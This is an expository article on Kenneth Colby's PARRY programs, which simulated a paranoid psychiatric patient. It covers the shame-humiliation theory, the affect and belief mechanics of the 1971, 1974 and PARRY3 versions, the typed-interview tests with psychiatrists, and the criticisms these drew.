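# Kenneth Colby's Model of Inferences, Affects and Intentions in Paranoia

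## Colby's theory of paranoia and the first PARRY program

PARRY is a computer program that answers a psychiatrist's typed questions as a paranoid patient might. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built the first version at Stanford University with Sylvia Weber and Franklin Hilf, and the three described it in 1971. He and his students William Faught and Roger Parkison rebuilt it over the following years. The program is based on Colby's theory that paranoid people blame others to ward off shame about themselves. He wanted other psychiatrists to test the theory by interviewing the program as they would a patient and judging whether it behaved like one. By 1976 he was also using the theory to give advice on treating, managing and preventing paranoid disorders.

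Colby (1920–2001) came to computing from psychoanalysis. He earned his medical degree at Yale in 1943 and in 1951 published *A Primer for Psychotherapists*, a short introduction that many therapists admired. He later lost faith in his profession's evidence. In the University of California's memorial notice, *Kenneth Mark Colby*, two colleagues quote his complaint that case reports mixed facts with inventions, and that no reader could tell how a report related to what had happened in the session. He spent 1961–62 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), where he became convinced that computer models were a more scientific way to study the mind, and then joined Stanford's computer science department. Before PARRY, he worked on a model of neurosis, and CASBS's web page *Kenneth Colby* lists a 1964 paper with John Gilbert on programming it. In 1974 he moved to UCLA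 as a professor of psychiatry, where he stayed until 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (2001).

Colby was also dissatisfied with the existing theories of paranoia, which he reviewed in *The Paranoid Mode* (1974), a draft chapter for his book on the program. Freud had traced a man's persecutory delusions to an intolerable thought, "I love him", which the patient turns first into "I hate him" and then into "he hates me". Colby objected that there was no agreed way to detect this unconscious conflict. He also objected that psychoanalysts attributed the conflict to everyone, although not everyone becomes paranoid, and that openly homosexual people can be paranoid too.

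Colby's general objection to theories written as prose was that a reader cannot easily tell whether the assumptions contradict one another, whether they are all needed, or what observation would count against the theory. A program will not run unless its assumptions are spelled out, and a psychiatrist can then compare its answers with a patient's. This is a good reason to write a program, but rules that run together may still be false of people. Colby, Weber and Hilf granted in *Artificial Paranoia* (1971) that even a successful imitation would not settle whether each separate hypothesis was true.

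### What Colby meant by paranoia

Colby and colleagues used the word "paranoid" for a mode of thinking, feeling and acting characterized by persecutory delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that others intend to harm or wrong one. The term covered more than paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists also saw this mode in other diagnoses, such as paranoid personality and paranoid state, and they often disagreed about which diagnosis a patient had. But studies had found 80 to 95 per cent agreement on whether a patient was paranoid at all. Since expert judges would have to decide whether the program was a success, it made sense to choose a category on which experts agreed.

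The word "false" in the definition is hard to apply. Colby and his co-workers admitted that, in practice, they could only identify a delusion as a belief that its holder accepts and other people reject. Colby also noted in the draft chapter that some of these beliefs turn out to be true. Others become true because the patient accuses people until they turn against him.

Colby illustrated the paranoid mode by asking readers to imagine a spy in a hostile country. The spy can take nothing at face value, because anyone he meets may be an enemy and an event that seems unrelated to him may be a move against him. Much of what a clinician sees in a paranoid patient fits this picture. The patient is suspicious, slow to confide and watchful for schemes. He takes unrelated events, such as a newspaper headline, to be about himself. He is hypersensitive to criticism and touchy about particular topics;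 a man who believes that the Mafia is after him may bristle at a mention of Italy. He fears that others will attack or control him, and he is hostile to those he suspects, sometimes in long tirades. Colby added rigidity to the list. The patient neither apologises nor accepts apologies, because changing a belief would mean admitting he was wrong.

### The shame-humiliation theory

Colby set out his explanation of paranoia in *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode* (1974), another draft chapter. The sequence begins when something suggests to the patient that he is defective. This may be another person's remark, or a wish or action of his own that he judges inadequate. His mind then rehearses accepting blame, which produces a warning. Colby called this warning a signal of shame in an earlier draft with the same title (1973), and described it as a fall in self-esteem in 1974. In both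 versions, the warning is that actually accepting blame would end in humiliation, the painful state of being unacceptable to himself and others.

So he rehearses an alternative, in which somebody else is at fault. This triggers no warning, so he adopts it and concludes that others have wronged him, rather than that he is inadequate. *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) gives the example of a patient who gathers that his interviewer thinks he is crazy, and infers that the interviewer must be incompetent.

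Colby regarded the strategy of blaming others as inefficient because it amplifies the states it is meant to prevent. A man who accuses and belittles those around him provokes them to criticise or punish him, which exposes him to the humiliation he was trying to avoid. Their hostility is now real, and he can take it as proof that he was right about them. Each side's response then gives the other a new reason to be hostile.

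The central idea came from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who saw the paranoid posture as an attempt to cope with humiliation. In his account, the paranoid person constantly watches for insults to minimize his humiliation, and eventually treats all information as if it were relevant to that danger. Tomkins also developed a general theory of affects, or emotions, with a small set of primary ones. Colby turned the idea about paranoia into a sequence of steps that could be programmed. He thought the sequence could include Freud's theory as a special case, because a man who considers homosexual interests a defect, in a community that condemns them, has a reason to expect accusation and to deflect it.

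Colby called the evidence for his theory scattered. In 1964, experimental reports by Silverman and by Venables indicated that paranoid schizophrenics scan their visual fields more extensively than other schizophrenic patients, which fits the idea that they search for threats. Heilbrun and Norbert found in 1971 that a recording of a mother censuring her son disrupted paranoid schizophrenics' work on a mental task, which fits a special sensitivity to blame. Neither result shows people rehearsing self-blame and then blaming others, and Colby conceded that this part of the theory had weaker support. The subjects were also schizophrenic, so they represent only some of the people his definition covers.

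Colby limited his theory to how a paranoid person operates in the present, during a conversation of perhaps 20 to 60 minutes. It does not explain why the person condemns some of his own acts and not others, or how he came to handle blame in this way, so it leaves open why only some people become paranoid.

### The invented patient and the typed interview

The program had to answer personal questions such as "How old are you?", which a general theory does not cover, so Colby and his co-workers invented a patient. He is a single man of 28 with no siblings, who lives alone, seldom sees his parents, and is touchy about his family, his religion and sex. He bets on horses. A few months before the interview he quarrelled with a bookmaker who, he says, had failed to pay him, and in the 1971 version he beat the man up. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookmakers pay the underworld for protection,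 and that this one might have him injured or killed by the Mafia. He is now in hospital and thinks he should not be there. He wants to tell his story, but only to somebody he can trust, and he drops hints to see how the interviewer reacts. In the 1971 version he is Frank Smith, a post office clerk. By 1973 he had become a stock clerk at Sears, and in the 1974 report he gives his name as Pat Smith.

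The psychiatric interview suited the purpose because psychiatrists ordinarily use it to decide whether somebody is paranoid. It is also narrow. Faught and colleagues pointed out that the two parties can act on each other only through words, and that the program needs beliefs about little more than the interviewer, the patient and the progress of the conversation. But the interview still involves beliefs, feelings and goals, all of which are affected by paranoia according to the theory.

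Psychiatrists conducted the interview by teletype, a typewriter connected to the computer, so the program did not need a face or voice. This also allowed a fair comparison with human patients, whom a psychiatrist could interview over the same equipment. The Stanford group printed each message at the other end only after the sender had finished it, so that hesitations, erasures and uneven typing would not reveal whether the sender was a person or the program.

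### The 1971 program

The first program has three affect variables: fear, anger and mistrust. Each is a number from 0 to 20 that represents the current strength of the emotion. In the later version, the primary affects are fear, anger and shame.

Fear and anger start at either 0 (low) or 10 (mild), because Colby and colleagues reasoned that a patient who agrees to an interview cannot be very frightened or angry yet. Mistrust starts at either 0, which still represents some mild mistrust, or 15. The program had a weak and a strong version. The weak version starts all three variables at their lowest values and raises fear and anger more slowly. Only the strong version has an organised delusion about the Mafia, which an interviewer can draw out.

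The program searches each remark the interviewer types for key words in a fixed order. It looks first for a hint that the patient is mentally ill, then for a reference to the Mafia delusion, then for a sensitive topic such as religion or the patient's appearance. It then looks for "flares", topics indirectly connected with the delusion, such as betting or the police. The eight flare concepts are weighted by their closeness to the Mafia, and each points to another, so the program can lead the conversation from horses towards gangsters. Last, it looks for comments on how the interviewer and patient are getting on, including threats and apologies. A physical threat raises fear, and an attempt to belittle or control the patient raises anger. Some remarks, such as a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill, raise both.

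The size of the change depends on how much room is left on the scale:

new fear = old fear + rise × (20 − old fear)

Anger rises by the same formula, with a percentage that varies with the kind of remark. If the percentage for an insult is 30, the insult raises anger from 0 to 6, but from 10 only to 13. Any increase in fear or anger also raises mistrust, by half that percentage of the distance between mistrust and 20, so the same insult would raise mistrust from 0 to 3. (The published formula uses the affect variable itself in place of the percentage, which would send mistrust far off the scale, so the percentage was presumably intended.)

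After each exchange, anger drops by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. The insulted patient's anger is gone after six exchanges, but his mistrust would take 48 to fall to its minimum. That minimum has also risen from 0 to 0.6, because every rise in fear or anger raises it permanently. Once an interviewer has alarmed or angered this patient, the interviewer can calm him but cannot end the conversation more trusted than at the start. Colby and his co-workers chose the numbers more or less arbitrarily to suit one imaginary man, and did not claim to have measured anything.

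These levels determine the reply unless the remark has already triggered a specific response. Fear takes precedence. If it is high, the program answers a question by asking about the interviewer's motives, and if it is extreme, the program types "Bye" and stops. If anger is high and fear is lower, it ignores what the interviewer typed and attacks him. If both are low enough, it tries to give an ordinary answer. Mistrust has a subtler effect. A compliment soothes a patient whose mistrust is low or moderate but angers a very mistrustful one, as if it were an attempt to win him over.

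In one demonstration, the interviewer asked the patient whether he was connected with the Mafia. The weak version shifted to the safer subject of racketeers. The strong version replied, "You know, they know me", and said that the Mafia spied on him and wanted to frame him. When the interviewer asked whether he was sure of this, the program's fear and anger rose and its mistrust jumped. It answered a later apology with "Forget the excuses, you guys are all alike."

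The exchange is convincing, but a reply that looks rigid and self-absorbed may reflect either the theory or the program's failure to understand the question. The program could not parse a sentence. If it failed to recognise a remark while a flare was under discussion, it produced its next line on the subject, and a reader would tend to attribute this to the patient's fixation on the topic. Colby and his co-workers openly acknowledged that this helped the program.

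In his draft chapters, Colby acknowledged that the version of the program he was describing had no procedures for the theory's opening steps, in which the patient rehearses self-blame, receives the warning and shifts the blame. The program starts with the patient already searching other people's words for ill will. Even a successful imitation of a paranoid patient therefore could not show that shame lay behind the behaviour.

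Shame was hard to add because of how Colby and his co-workers had built the program. Faught and colleagues reported in 1974 that it did not separate normal from paranoid processing, which made it very difficult to change either the theory or the underlying normal processes. Faught (1977), in *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model*, added that the earlier versions had relied on special processes for the paranoid phenomena. In Colby's theory, a person weighs what another has said about him, and shame interrupts as a warning when he is about to accept it. The 1971 program had no ordinary process of weighing and accepting for shame to interrupt.

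## How the later model turns a remark into a belief, a feeling and a goal

The rebuilt program has the ordinary mental processes that the 1971 version lacked, and paranoia alters how they run. *Inferences, affects, and intentions in a model of paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1977) describes a psychopathology as a modification of an organism's normal purposive behaviour. It divides that behaviour into three tasks: deriving facts about the environment, attending to one's needs and desires, and choosing goals that would satisfy them. The 1974 report makes the same division and prints the program's beliefs, rules and goals in full, with their numbers.

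Each time the interviewer types a remark, a separate language program matches it against stored patterns and passes its meaning to the model. The model then runs five processes in order, which Faught and colleagues call interface, inference, affect, intention and reply. They wanted to move away from programs in which the input alone determines the answer, so they made the patient's emotional state the main motivation for each response.

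The interface process prepares the doctor's remark for the rest of the model. It counts misspelled and unrecognised words, and looks for friendly or hostile words that the language program tends to skip, such as "lousy" in a question about the lousy hospital. It also completes fragments, using a list of likely follow-up questions that the program keeps after each of its replies. If the patient has said that gangsters spy on him and the doctor types "Who?", the program reads this as "Who spies on you?"

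### What the program infers

A belief in this program is a stored proposition with a truth value from 0 (no information) to 10 (the program has concluded it is true). The 1974 version has about 50 beliefs, all about things for which evidence can appear during a single interview: the doctor's character and intentions, the progress of the conversation, and the patient's own standing. The belief system excludes facts that do not change, such as the patient's age.

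About 150 inference rules act on the beliefs. When all of a rule's conditions hold, it either concludes a belief outright or adds a few points to that belief's truth value. "I will kill you" leads to the conclusion that the doctor wants to harm the patient. A question about how much money the patient makes adds only 2 points to the belief that he has none. Whenever the program concludes a belief, it tries every other rule that has that belief as a condition, so a single remark can start a chain of inferences. From the belief that the doctor wants to harm the patient, the program concludes that the doctor does not want to help him, that the doctor is not being helpful, and that the interview has been very bad so far.

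A belief and its negation have separate truth values, so evidence that the doctor wants to help does not cancel evidence that he does not. A compliment, for example, adds 4 points to the belief that the doctor is friendly and 2 points to the belief that he is not honest. This is a simple way to represent a patient who is ambivalent about someone. It also allows the patient to hold both a belief and its opposite as true. The 1974 program notes such contradictions but does nothing about them.

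The patient starts out fairly well disposed toward the doctor. "The doctor is friendly" begins at 4 and "the doctor is not friendly" at 2, while every belief about the patient's own defects begins at 0. The rules, however, make him easy to offend. "Do you have friends?", "What does your father do?" and "How far did you get in school?" are routine questions in a first interview, but each adds 2 points to an unflattering belief, respectively that he has no friends, that his family has low status, and that he could not make it in school. Other rules lead from specific beliefs to more general ones, such as that he is a loser because he has no friends, or that he is crazy because he needs special treatment.

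Most of the rules about the doctor are common sense, but one counts it as evidence of irrationality if the doctor types too many remarks that the language program cannot understand. This rule compounds a weakness of the 1971 program, whose failures to understand happened to look like symptoms. Because the 1974 program also counts such failures against the doctor, it is even harder for a reader of the transcript to separate the theory from the limits of the software.

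### How beliefs change fear, anger and shame

The 1974 program has three affect variables, anger, fear and shame, each ranging from 0 to 20. It replaces the earlier model's mistrust variable with beliefs about whether the doctor is honest, friendly and willing to help.

Certain beliefs raise certain affects when the program finds evidence for them. Each has an increment *j* between 0 and 1, which changes the level *A* of the affect by a formula of the same form as in 1971:

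new *A* = *A* + *j*(20 − *A*)

Faught and colleagues give this rule in words. Their list of increments is short:

| Belief | Fear | Anger | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor believes the patient is crazy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The doctor wants to harm the patient | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| The doctor insults the patient | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The doctor has Mafia connections | – | – | 0.3 |
| The doctor is hostile | – | 0.3 | – |
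| The doctor does not believe the patient | – | 0.3 | – |
| The doctor is not honest | – | 0.2 | – |
| The patient is crazy, dumb, dishonest or a loser | – | – | 0.2 |

Suppose that fear stands at 0 and the doctor types "You are crazy." The program concludes that the doctor believes the patient is crazy, and fear rises to 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. The doctor then types "I will kill you", and fear rises to 8 + 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 14. The death threat has the larger increment but adds only 6 points, because fear is already closer to its maximum of 20. This calculation leaves out the decay of fear between remarks and its amplification in the paranoid mode. It also uses the listed increments without adjustment, although a belief that only gains some evidence moves the affects half as much as one the program concludes.

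The figure of 14 matters because it appears in an inference rule. If fear has reached 14, and the program has concluded that the doctor wants to harm the patient and is dominating the conversation, it infers that the doctor has Mafia connections. The patient reasons that a domineering man who means him harm and frightens him this badly must belong to the organisation he already fears. Earlier beliefs raised the patient's fear, which now serves as a premise for a new belief.

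That belief raises shame but not fear in the 1974 list, which is surprising because the patient believes the Mafia is after him. Faught's 1977 thesis adds a rule that raises fear by 0.2.

### Choosing a goal and a reply

The program has twelve intentions, or goals. In order of priority, the patient may want to leave, to respond to his shame, to deal with other strong feelings, to stop, to comment on the encounter, to get his delusions confirmed, to tell the doctor about them, to get help, to comment on the doctor's Mafia connections, on his many factual questions or on his games, or simply to interact. Each intention has a strength from 0 to 10 and becomes active at 5. If several are active, the program acts on the one with the highest priority.

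At first, only the lowest goal, interacting, is active. The annotated interview in the 1974 report shows how another takes over. By the time the doctor has asked what the patient does for a living, the program has inferred that the doctor is able and willing to help and has already been somewhat helpful. That last belief adds 7 points to the goal of getting help, which started at 2. To get help, the patient must bring up his quarrel with the bookmaker, but he waits for a lull. Ten questions later the doctor types "Tell me more", and the patient asks, "Do you know anything about bookies?" The doctor has not mentioned gambling; the patient raises it because of the goal of getting help, which the program has held since early in the conversation.

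Several beliefs about the doctor can strengthen the patient's goal of leaving. The goal gains 3 points if the patient believes that the doctor thinks he is crazy, 2 if he believes that the doctor wants to harm him and 1 if he believes that the doctor is hostile. The two remarks in the fear example support all three beliefs, so they would bring the goal to at least 6 and the patient would try to end the interview. But none of these rules applies once the patient has concluded that the doctor is helpful. The patient in the annotated interview reaches that conclusion early, which is probably why he stays to the end although the doctor offends him repeatedly.

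Strong emotion can bypass the usual competition between goals. The affect process first checks whether the patient should end the interview. If not, and one of the affects is extreme, it directly triggers the goal of responding to shame or of dealing with strong feelings. The order of these checks may explain a discrepancy in the report, whose main text ranks responding to shame above every other goal while its appendix ranks leaving higher.

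Each intention has a small program that selects an action. When the patient intends to comment on the doctor's Mafia connections, he panics if his fear is high. If his fear is low and he has concluded that the doctor plays games, he asks why, and his anger drops. Otherwise he asks why the doctor brought up the Mafia.

The reply process then chooses the wording. For a factual question it retrieves the stored answer, and for an action such as an insult it picks from a list of equivalent sentences. It also scans the sentence it is about to print, because the patient's own words can affect him. For example, he becomes somewhat fearful the first time he introduces the story of the bookmaker. Finally, it lowers all three affects a little to represent passing time. Certain actions, such as attacking the interviewer or withdrawing, lower them further.

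Faught and colleagues thought the interaction among the three main processes was too primitive. The order of priorities never changes, and the program acts on only one goal at a time. A real patient might want help, fear the doctor and resent his questions at the same time, and show all three in one sentence.

### The paranoid mode

Up to this point, the cycle could describe a touchy but otherwise normal person. The paranoid mode interrupts it when evidence supports one of four self-defectiveness beliefs: that the patient is dishonest, stupid, crazy or worthless. The evidence comes from what other people appear to think of him. Faught and colleagues assume that he has already thought about his past actions and come to terms with them, so only another person's judgement can unsettle him.

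Such evidence raises shame. If shame crosses a threshold, the program does the following:

1. It returns the self-defectiveness belief to the truth value it had before the remark.
2. It infers another belief that would explain the doctor's opinion, usually that there is something wrong with the doctor or that he is malevolent.
3. It lowers shame, though not all the way to its earlier level.
4. It sets up the goal of responding to shame, which leads to a strong action such as an attack, an insult, a lie or withdrawal.

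The later model is the first program to implement the central part of Colby's theory, though it simplifies it. In the theory, the patient stops short of believing that he is at fault, but in the program the evidence first strengthens that belief and the program then reverses the increase. An interviewer would not notice the difference, because the program prints nothing until the cycle is complete. As Faught and colleagues describe it, the program also blames the doctor directly, without the rehearsal that comes first in the theory.

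In the annotated interview, shame accumulates over many exchanges before the paranoid mode begins. When the doctor asks how much the patient earns an hour, he answers, "My salary is none of your business." His shame rises, but not enough to trigger the mode. Much later the doctor tells him that he appears to be very sick, and his fear, anger and shame all rise extremely. The paranoid mode begins only three exchanges after that, with a milder question about whether he needs psychiatric treatment. "I don't want to talk about it," he replies. At the next question the program concludes that the doctor is abnormal and that doctors in general are bad. The doctor then asks how he feels, and he answers, "I am perfectly fine," which the annotation marks as a lie.

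The episode has lasting effects on shame, fear and anger. Each has a minimum level, which is 0 when the interview starts. The paranoid mode raises the minimums for fear and anger in proportion to shame, and raises the minimum for shame to half the highest level shame has reached. If shame has peaked at 16, it can no longer drop below 8. An insult with an increment of 0.3 will then raise it from 8 to 11.6, whereas the same insult at the start of the interview would have raised it from 0 to 6. High shame also enlarges the increments, so fear and anger become more volatile.

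In the 1971 version, only mistrust had a rising minimum. In the 1974 version, shame has a rising minimum, which makes relapse into the paranoid mode easier. The mode ends when shame falls below the threshold, either with time or because the doctor apologises. If the doctor counterattacks immediately, the patient may stay in the mode for the rest of the interview. If the doctor attacks after the patient has calmed down, the mode will return at a higher level of shame.

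### Paranoia from ordinary rules

In the 1974 model, the paranoid mode is still a special procedure that interrupts the normal ones. Faught removed it in PARRY3, the version he described in his thesis. He wanted paranoid behaviour to come from the same motivational processes as any other behaviour, and concluded that it could be explained as an extremely skewed use of them.

He built this version as a production system, a program made of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Of its roughly 300 rules, some 200 are interpretation patterns, which recognise a situation, and 100 are action patterns, which specify what to do. On each pass the program updates the affects and other conditions, activates every rule whose conditions hold, combines the proposed actions where it can, and carries out the one that responds to the strongest affect. It makes two to five passes for each exchange.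 Beliefs, intentions and affects can all appear in the same rules, so an emotion can influence how the program interprets a remark as well as how it answers.

There are now six affects: fear, anger, shame, distress, interest and joy. Each runs from 0 to 10, and the rules usually refer to three bands, low (0–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The update formula is the old one with 10 in place of 20. (Faught's illustration, in which an increment of 0.25 takes fear from 4 to 8, works only on the 20-point scale. On the new scale fear would reach 5.5.)

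In this version, the patient can also become ashamed because he is coping badly, even if the doctor has said nothing against him. Shame rises when the program has no action pattern for a situation or when an action fails to bring the expected result, and a rule can raise it when the program is confused about what to do. Shame also adds to distress, which increases with the sum of the other negative affects.

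Faught illustrates the rules with the remark "I find you interesting." One rule turns it into the belief that the interviewer finds the patient interesting. If shame is high, that belief counts as an insult under another rule, which raises anger. If joy is high, it counts as a compliment under a different rule, which raises joy further. An insult leads the patient to defend himself. Once he has done so, his anger falls, which removes his motive to continue. If shame and joy are both high, he still defends himself, because the program responds to negative affects before positive ones.

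The 1974 patient had also taken this remark as a mild insult and asked, "Are you trying to say something?" But that program stored a remark's type, such as threat, insult or apology, together with its meaning. In the later version a remark has no fixed type, and how the patient takes it depends on the patient's state. This is closer to what clinicians mean by suspiciousness, and it needs no rule that applies only to paranoid people, but it makes the theory harder to locate in the program. A critic of the 1974 version could dispute the four steps of the paranoid mode one by one. In PARRY3 the same claims are spread across several hundred rules, many of which exist only to keep a conversation going.

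*Modeling a paranoid mind* (Colby, 1981) describes a production-rule model in which an "object system" handles the interview and a "metasystem" evaluates how well the object system is achieving its goals.

Colby did not count the model's numbers as part of the theory, so the theory does not imply that a patient who is told he is crazy moves three tenths of the way towards maximum shame. The program's behaviour still depends on these numbers. With smaller increments or a higher threshold, it might have given an ordinary answer to the question about psychiatric treatment.

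## What tests with psychiatrists showed about the model

Colby tested whether expert judges could tell the program from real patients, a procedure called an indistinguishability test. The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested the method in 1950. In his first game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to pass for one. In a second game, one player is a computer and the judge tries to identify it. Colby's group used both kinds of question, asking some judges how paranoid an interviewee was, without mentioning computers, and asking others which of two interviewees was the computer.

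### Tests of the early program

Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, began by having judges rate the degree of paranoia in initial interviews with paranoid patients and with versions of the program. The two sets of interviews were similar enough for the group to call the simulation successful. Psychiatrists who interviewed the program and psychiatrists who only read the transcripts agreed that it was paranoid. But none of them knew that a computer was involved, so they had no reason to look for signs of one.

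In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) then told the judges about the computer. Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed one paranoid patient and the 1971 program by teletype. They were still not told that one interviewee was a program, to keep them from asking irrelevant questions. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts, each pair from the same interviewer, to 100 randomly chosen American psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right.

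Psychiatrists may know patients well but not know what a program's mistakes look like, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy were about 36 to 67 per cent for psychiatrists and 36 to 60 per cent for computer scientists.

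One published pair of transcripts suggests why the task was hard. The patient says that the Hell's Angels have a contract out on his life and that he wants "a war with guns and knives". The program, under the name Harold Smith, complains that people stare at him and that gangsters have too much power. When the doctor asks how he likes the hospital, he replies, "I don't communicate very much with others." The reply misses the question, but a reader can again attribute that to illness.

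The readers could not ask questions, and the interviewers did not suspect that a machine was involved, so they had no reason to try to expose one. The transcripts came from only eight pairs of interviews, so the percentages are better evidence of how readers vary than of how the program would perform in other conversations. Colby and Hilf described a stricter test, in which experts in both psychiatry and computer science would conduct the interviews. They said that the 1971 program would fail it because of its limited language and concepts.

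Ratings of particular qualities showed differences that had not appeared when judges had to tell patient from computer. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974), a memo answering objections from colleagues and students, reported ratings of how well each interviewee understood the interviewer. On a scale from 0 to 9, patients averaged 7.42, an earlier version of the program 5.25 and the improved PARRY2 5.48. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the program and the patients. Colby thought ratings were the stronger test. He argued that nobody had worked out what counts as human behaviour over a teletype, so judges asked to spot the machine will accept almost anything as human.

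### Psychiatrists question the later program

Heiser, Colby, Faught and Parkison came closer to the stricter test in *Can psychiatrists distinguish a computer simulation of paranoia from the real thing?* (1980). This time the judges, five psychiatrists, conducted the interviews themselves. Each interviewed one patient and one program by teletype, and all five judged both interviewees paranoid. They also had to say whether each interviewee was a patient or a computer, and were right in five of the ten cases.

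Ten judgements are too few to tell whether the psychiatrists were guessing or were fairly good at recognising the program. If the judgements were independent, five right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Psychiatrists who could recognise the program 70 per cent of the time would still score five or fewer out of ten in roughly one such experiment in seven. Whenever failing to find a difference counts as success, a smaller experiment is easier for the program to pass.

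The judgements were not independent either, since each psychiatrist made two. A psychiatrist who decided that one interviewee was the computer would probably call the other the patient, and would then be right twice or wrong twice. The experiment therefore provided less information than ten separate judges would have. At least one psychiatrist must have put both interviewees in the same category, however, because the total of five correct judgements is odd.

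The psychiatrists unanimously judged the program paranoid, but they interviewed only patients and the program, so the result does not show how readily they would have found paranoia in an ordinary person who typed guarded answers. Colby's 1981 article *Modeling a paranoid mind* appeared with commentaries by other researchers, and three of them cited a 1973 study relevant to this problem. In that study, David Rosenhan reported that healthy people gained admission to psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, and that the staff did not realize they were healthy.

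### What a successful imitation supports

The tests directly assessed only whether the program's answers in a typed interview resemble those of a paranoid patient. Colby called this resemblance functional equivalence, and in 1981 he claimed success only at that level. Structural equivalence would also require the processes that produce the answers to correspond to the patient's. Even if a patient's mind went through the same cycle of inference, feeling and goal as the later program, the theory could still be false, because fear, not shame, might drive him to blame others.

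Colby accepted in 1981 that an indistinguishability test is a weak test of a theory, and the history of his own program supports this. Readers could not pick out the 1971 version, although it had neither a shame variable nor a procedure for shifting blame. The later version had both, and interviewers who tested it also performed at chance level. The tests differed in other ways, so they do not compare the versions directly, but they show that a program can pass a test of this kind without the central part of Colby's theory.

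A failure would have been almost as hard to interpret. If every psychiatrist had recognised the program, the reason might have been a false theory or a misread question about the patient's job.

Colby defended structural equivalence by comparing birds with aeroplanes. They have different materials and parts, but at a sufficiently abstract level the same principles explain how both fly. In the same way, he argued, a program and a patient could share an organisation of beliefs, feelings and goals. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that PARRY contains no neurons, but it is much weaker as evidence that the program and the patient do share an organisation. Engineers can confirm that the same principles apply to birds and aeroplanes by measuring lift on both kinds of wing. Colby could inspect the shame variable in his program, but he had no comparable measurement of a patient during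 an interview.

### Canned replies and limited knowledge

Colby called one of the objections in his 1974 memo "weighty". The programmers had written the program's replies in advance, and these sounded so typical of paranoid patients that they alone might have led psychiatrists to diagnose paranoia. If so, the theory of humiliation was "excess baggage".

Colby replied that a program with a list of paranoid-sounding sentences still has to choose the right one. His group had tested a version that chose at random, and psychiatrists rated how much thought disorder it showed on a scale from 0 to 9. The random version averaged 5.94, against 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for real patients. This shows that the choice of reply matters, but not that the theory is responsible for a good choice, because almost any rule that kept the replies relevant would make a program look less disordered than random selection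 does. To answer the objection, Colby needed a comparison with a program that chose relevant replies by rules unrelated to humiliation, which he did not include. He conceded that language production was one of the model's major shortcomings and said that the group was trying to connect it more closely with the theory.

Other critics complained that the program understood too little, because it matched patterns and had no grammar. Colby answered that programs which analysed grammar were too fragile for a live interview in unrestricted English. A pattern-matcher could skip unfamiliar words and still identify the point of a remark. He considered any method that worked acceptable, because he was not proposing a theory of how people process language.

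A related complaint was that the program created an illusion, because people who saw it answer a few questions well assumed it could answer all the others that a person could. Colby replied that a model of a paranoid patient has to be paranoid, be a patient and be a person. He conceded that PARRY managed the first two reasonably well but failed at the third because it knew too little. He thought adding facts was trivial in principle, but warned that more facts without better procedures for using them could make a program perform worse.

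That answer works as a defense of the model as a study of paranoia, because general knowledge, such as the capital of France, is separate from a theory of shame. It is a weaker defense of the tests, because an interviewer who asks only psychiatric questions will rarely discover how little the program knows, and the readers in 1972 relied on interviewers who had asked only such questions.

### Weizenbaum's parody and rival explanations

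Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversational program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among Colby's best-known critics. According to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum introduced Weizenbaum to Colby when Weizenbaum was becoming interested in language.

Weizenbaum reportedly attacked the simulation of paranoia with a parody in a 1974 letter. According to second-hand accounts, the letter describes a program that simulates an unresponsive patient by never responding. A judge could not tell the program's output from such a patient's silence, but the program would not explain why the patient was silent.

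Whatever Weizenbaum's exact words were, he was right that a program can behave just as a patient does without explaining the patient's behaviour. But his imaginary silent program needs only one response to every input, whereas PARRY has to give varied and relevant answers to whatever a psychiatrist types. Far fewer programs could do that, so PARRY's success is better evidence than a silent program's would be, though it is still only evidence about the answers PARRY gives.

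In *Ten Criticisms*, Colby addressed the general point that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, though he did not mention Weizenbaum. He called the point "so true as to be an A-I truism". He argued that nobody can observe the mechanisms inside a patient, so a scientist has to guess at them by analogy and then look for evidence that makes the guess more plausible. He also proposed judging a model by whether researchers could test it and measurably improve it as a result. PARRY met that standard better than most programs of its day, whose builders had usually been content if the output looked right. But researchers can make a program more closely resemble patients without learning whether shame causes paranoia.

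There were other possible explanations for paranoia. The psychologist Brendan Maher had argued in 1974 that delusions can arise when people reason in an ordinary way about disturbed perceptions. Theo Manschreck, a psychiatrist at Harvard, cited Maher's paper in a later commentary on Colby's article. Another commentator, David Swanson, cited experiments on amphetamine-induced psychosis. If a drug can make people paranoid, shame may not be the starting point in every case, although a drugged person might still shift blame in the way Colby described. A programmer could presumably build a simulated patient who suspects the Mafia on either idea, and might give it much the same lines.

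### The theory's novelty and scope

Some of the commentaries concerned the theory more than the test. In *Colby's paranoia model: An old theory in a new frame?*, Izard and Masterson (1981) asked how much of the theory was new. Carroll Izard was a psychologist of emotion, and the commentary cites both volumes on affect by Tomkins, from whom Colby took his central idea.

Colby justified the new frame by arguing that earlier accounts of paranoia were too vague to test. To set his theory apart, he predicted in *Ten Criticisms* that a person who became less sensitive to humiliation would rely less on paranoid strategies. Testing this would give the right kind of evidence, because the prediction concerns patients and could turn out to be false. But a clinician could have derived it from Tomkins's account alone, without a computer. The program's contribution was to show that the steps could be written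 out in full and would run together.

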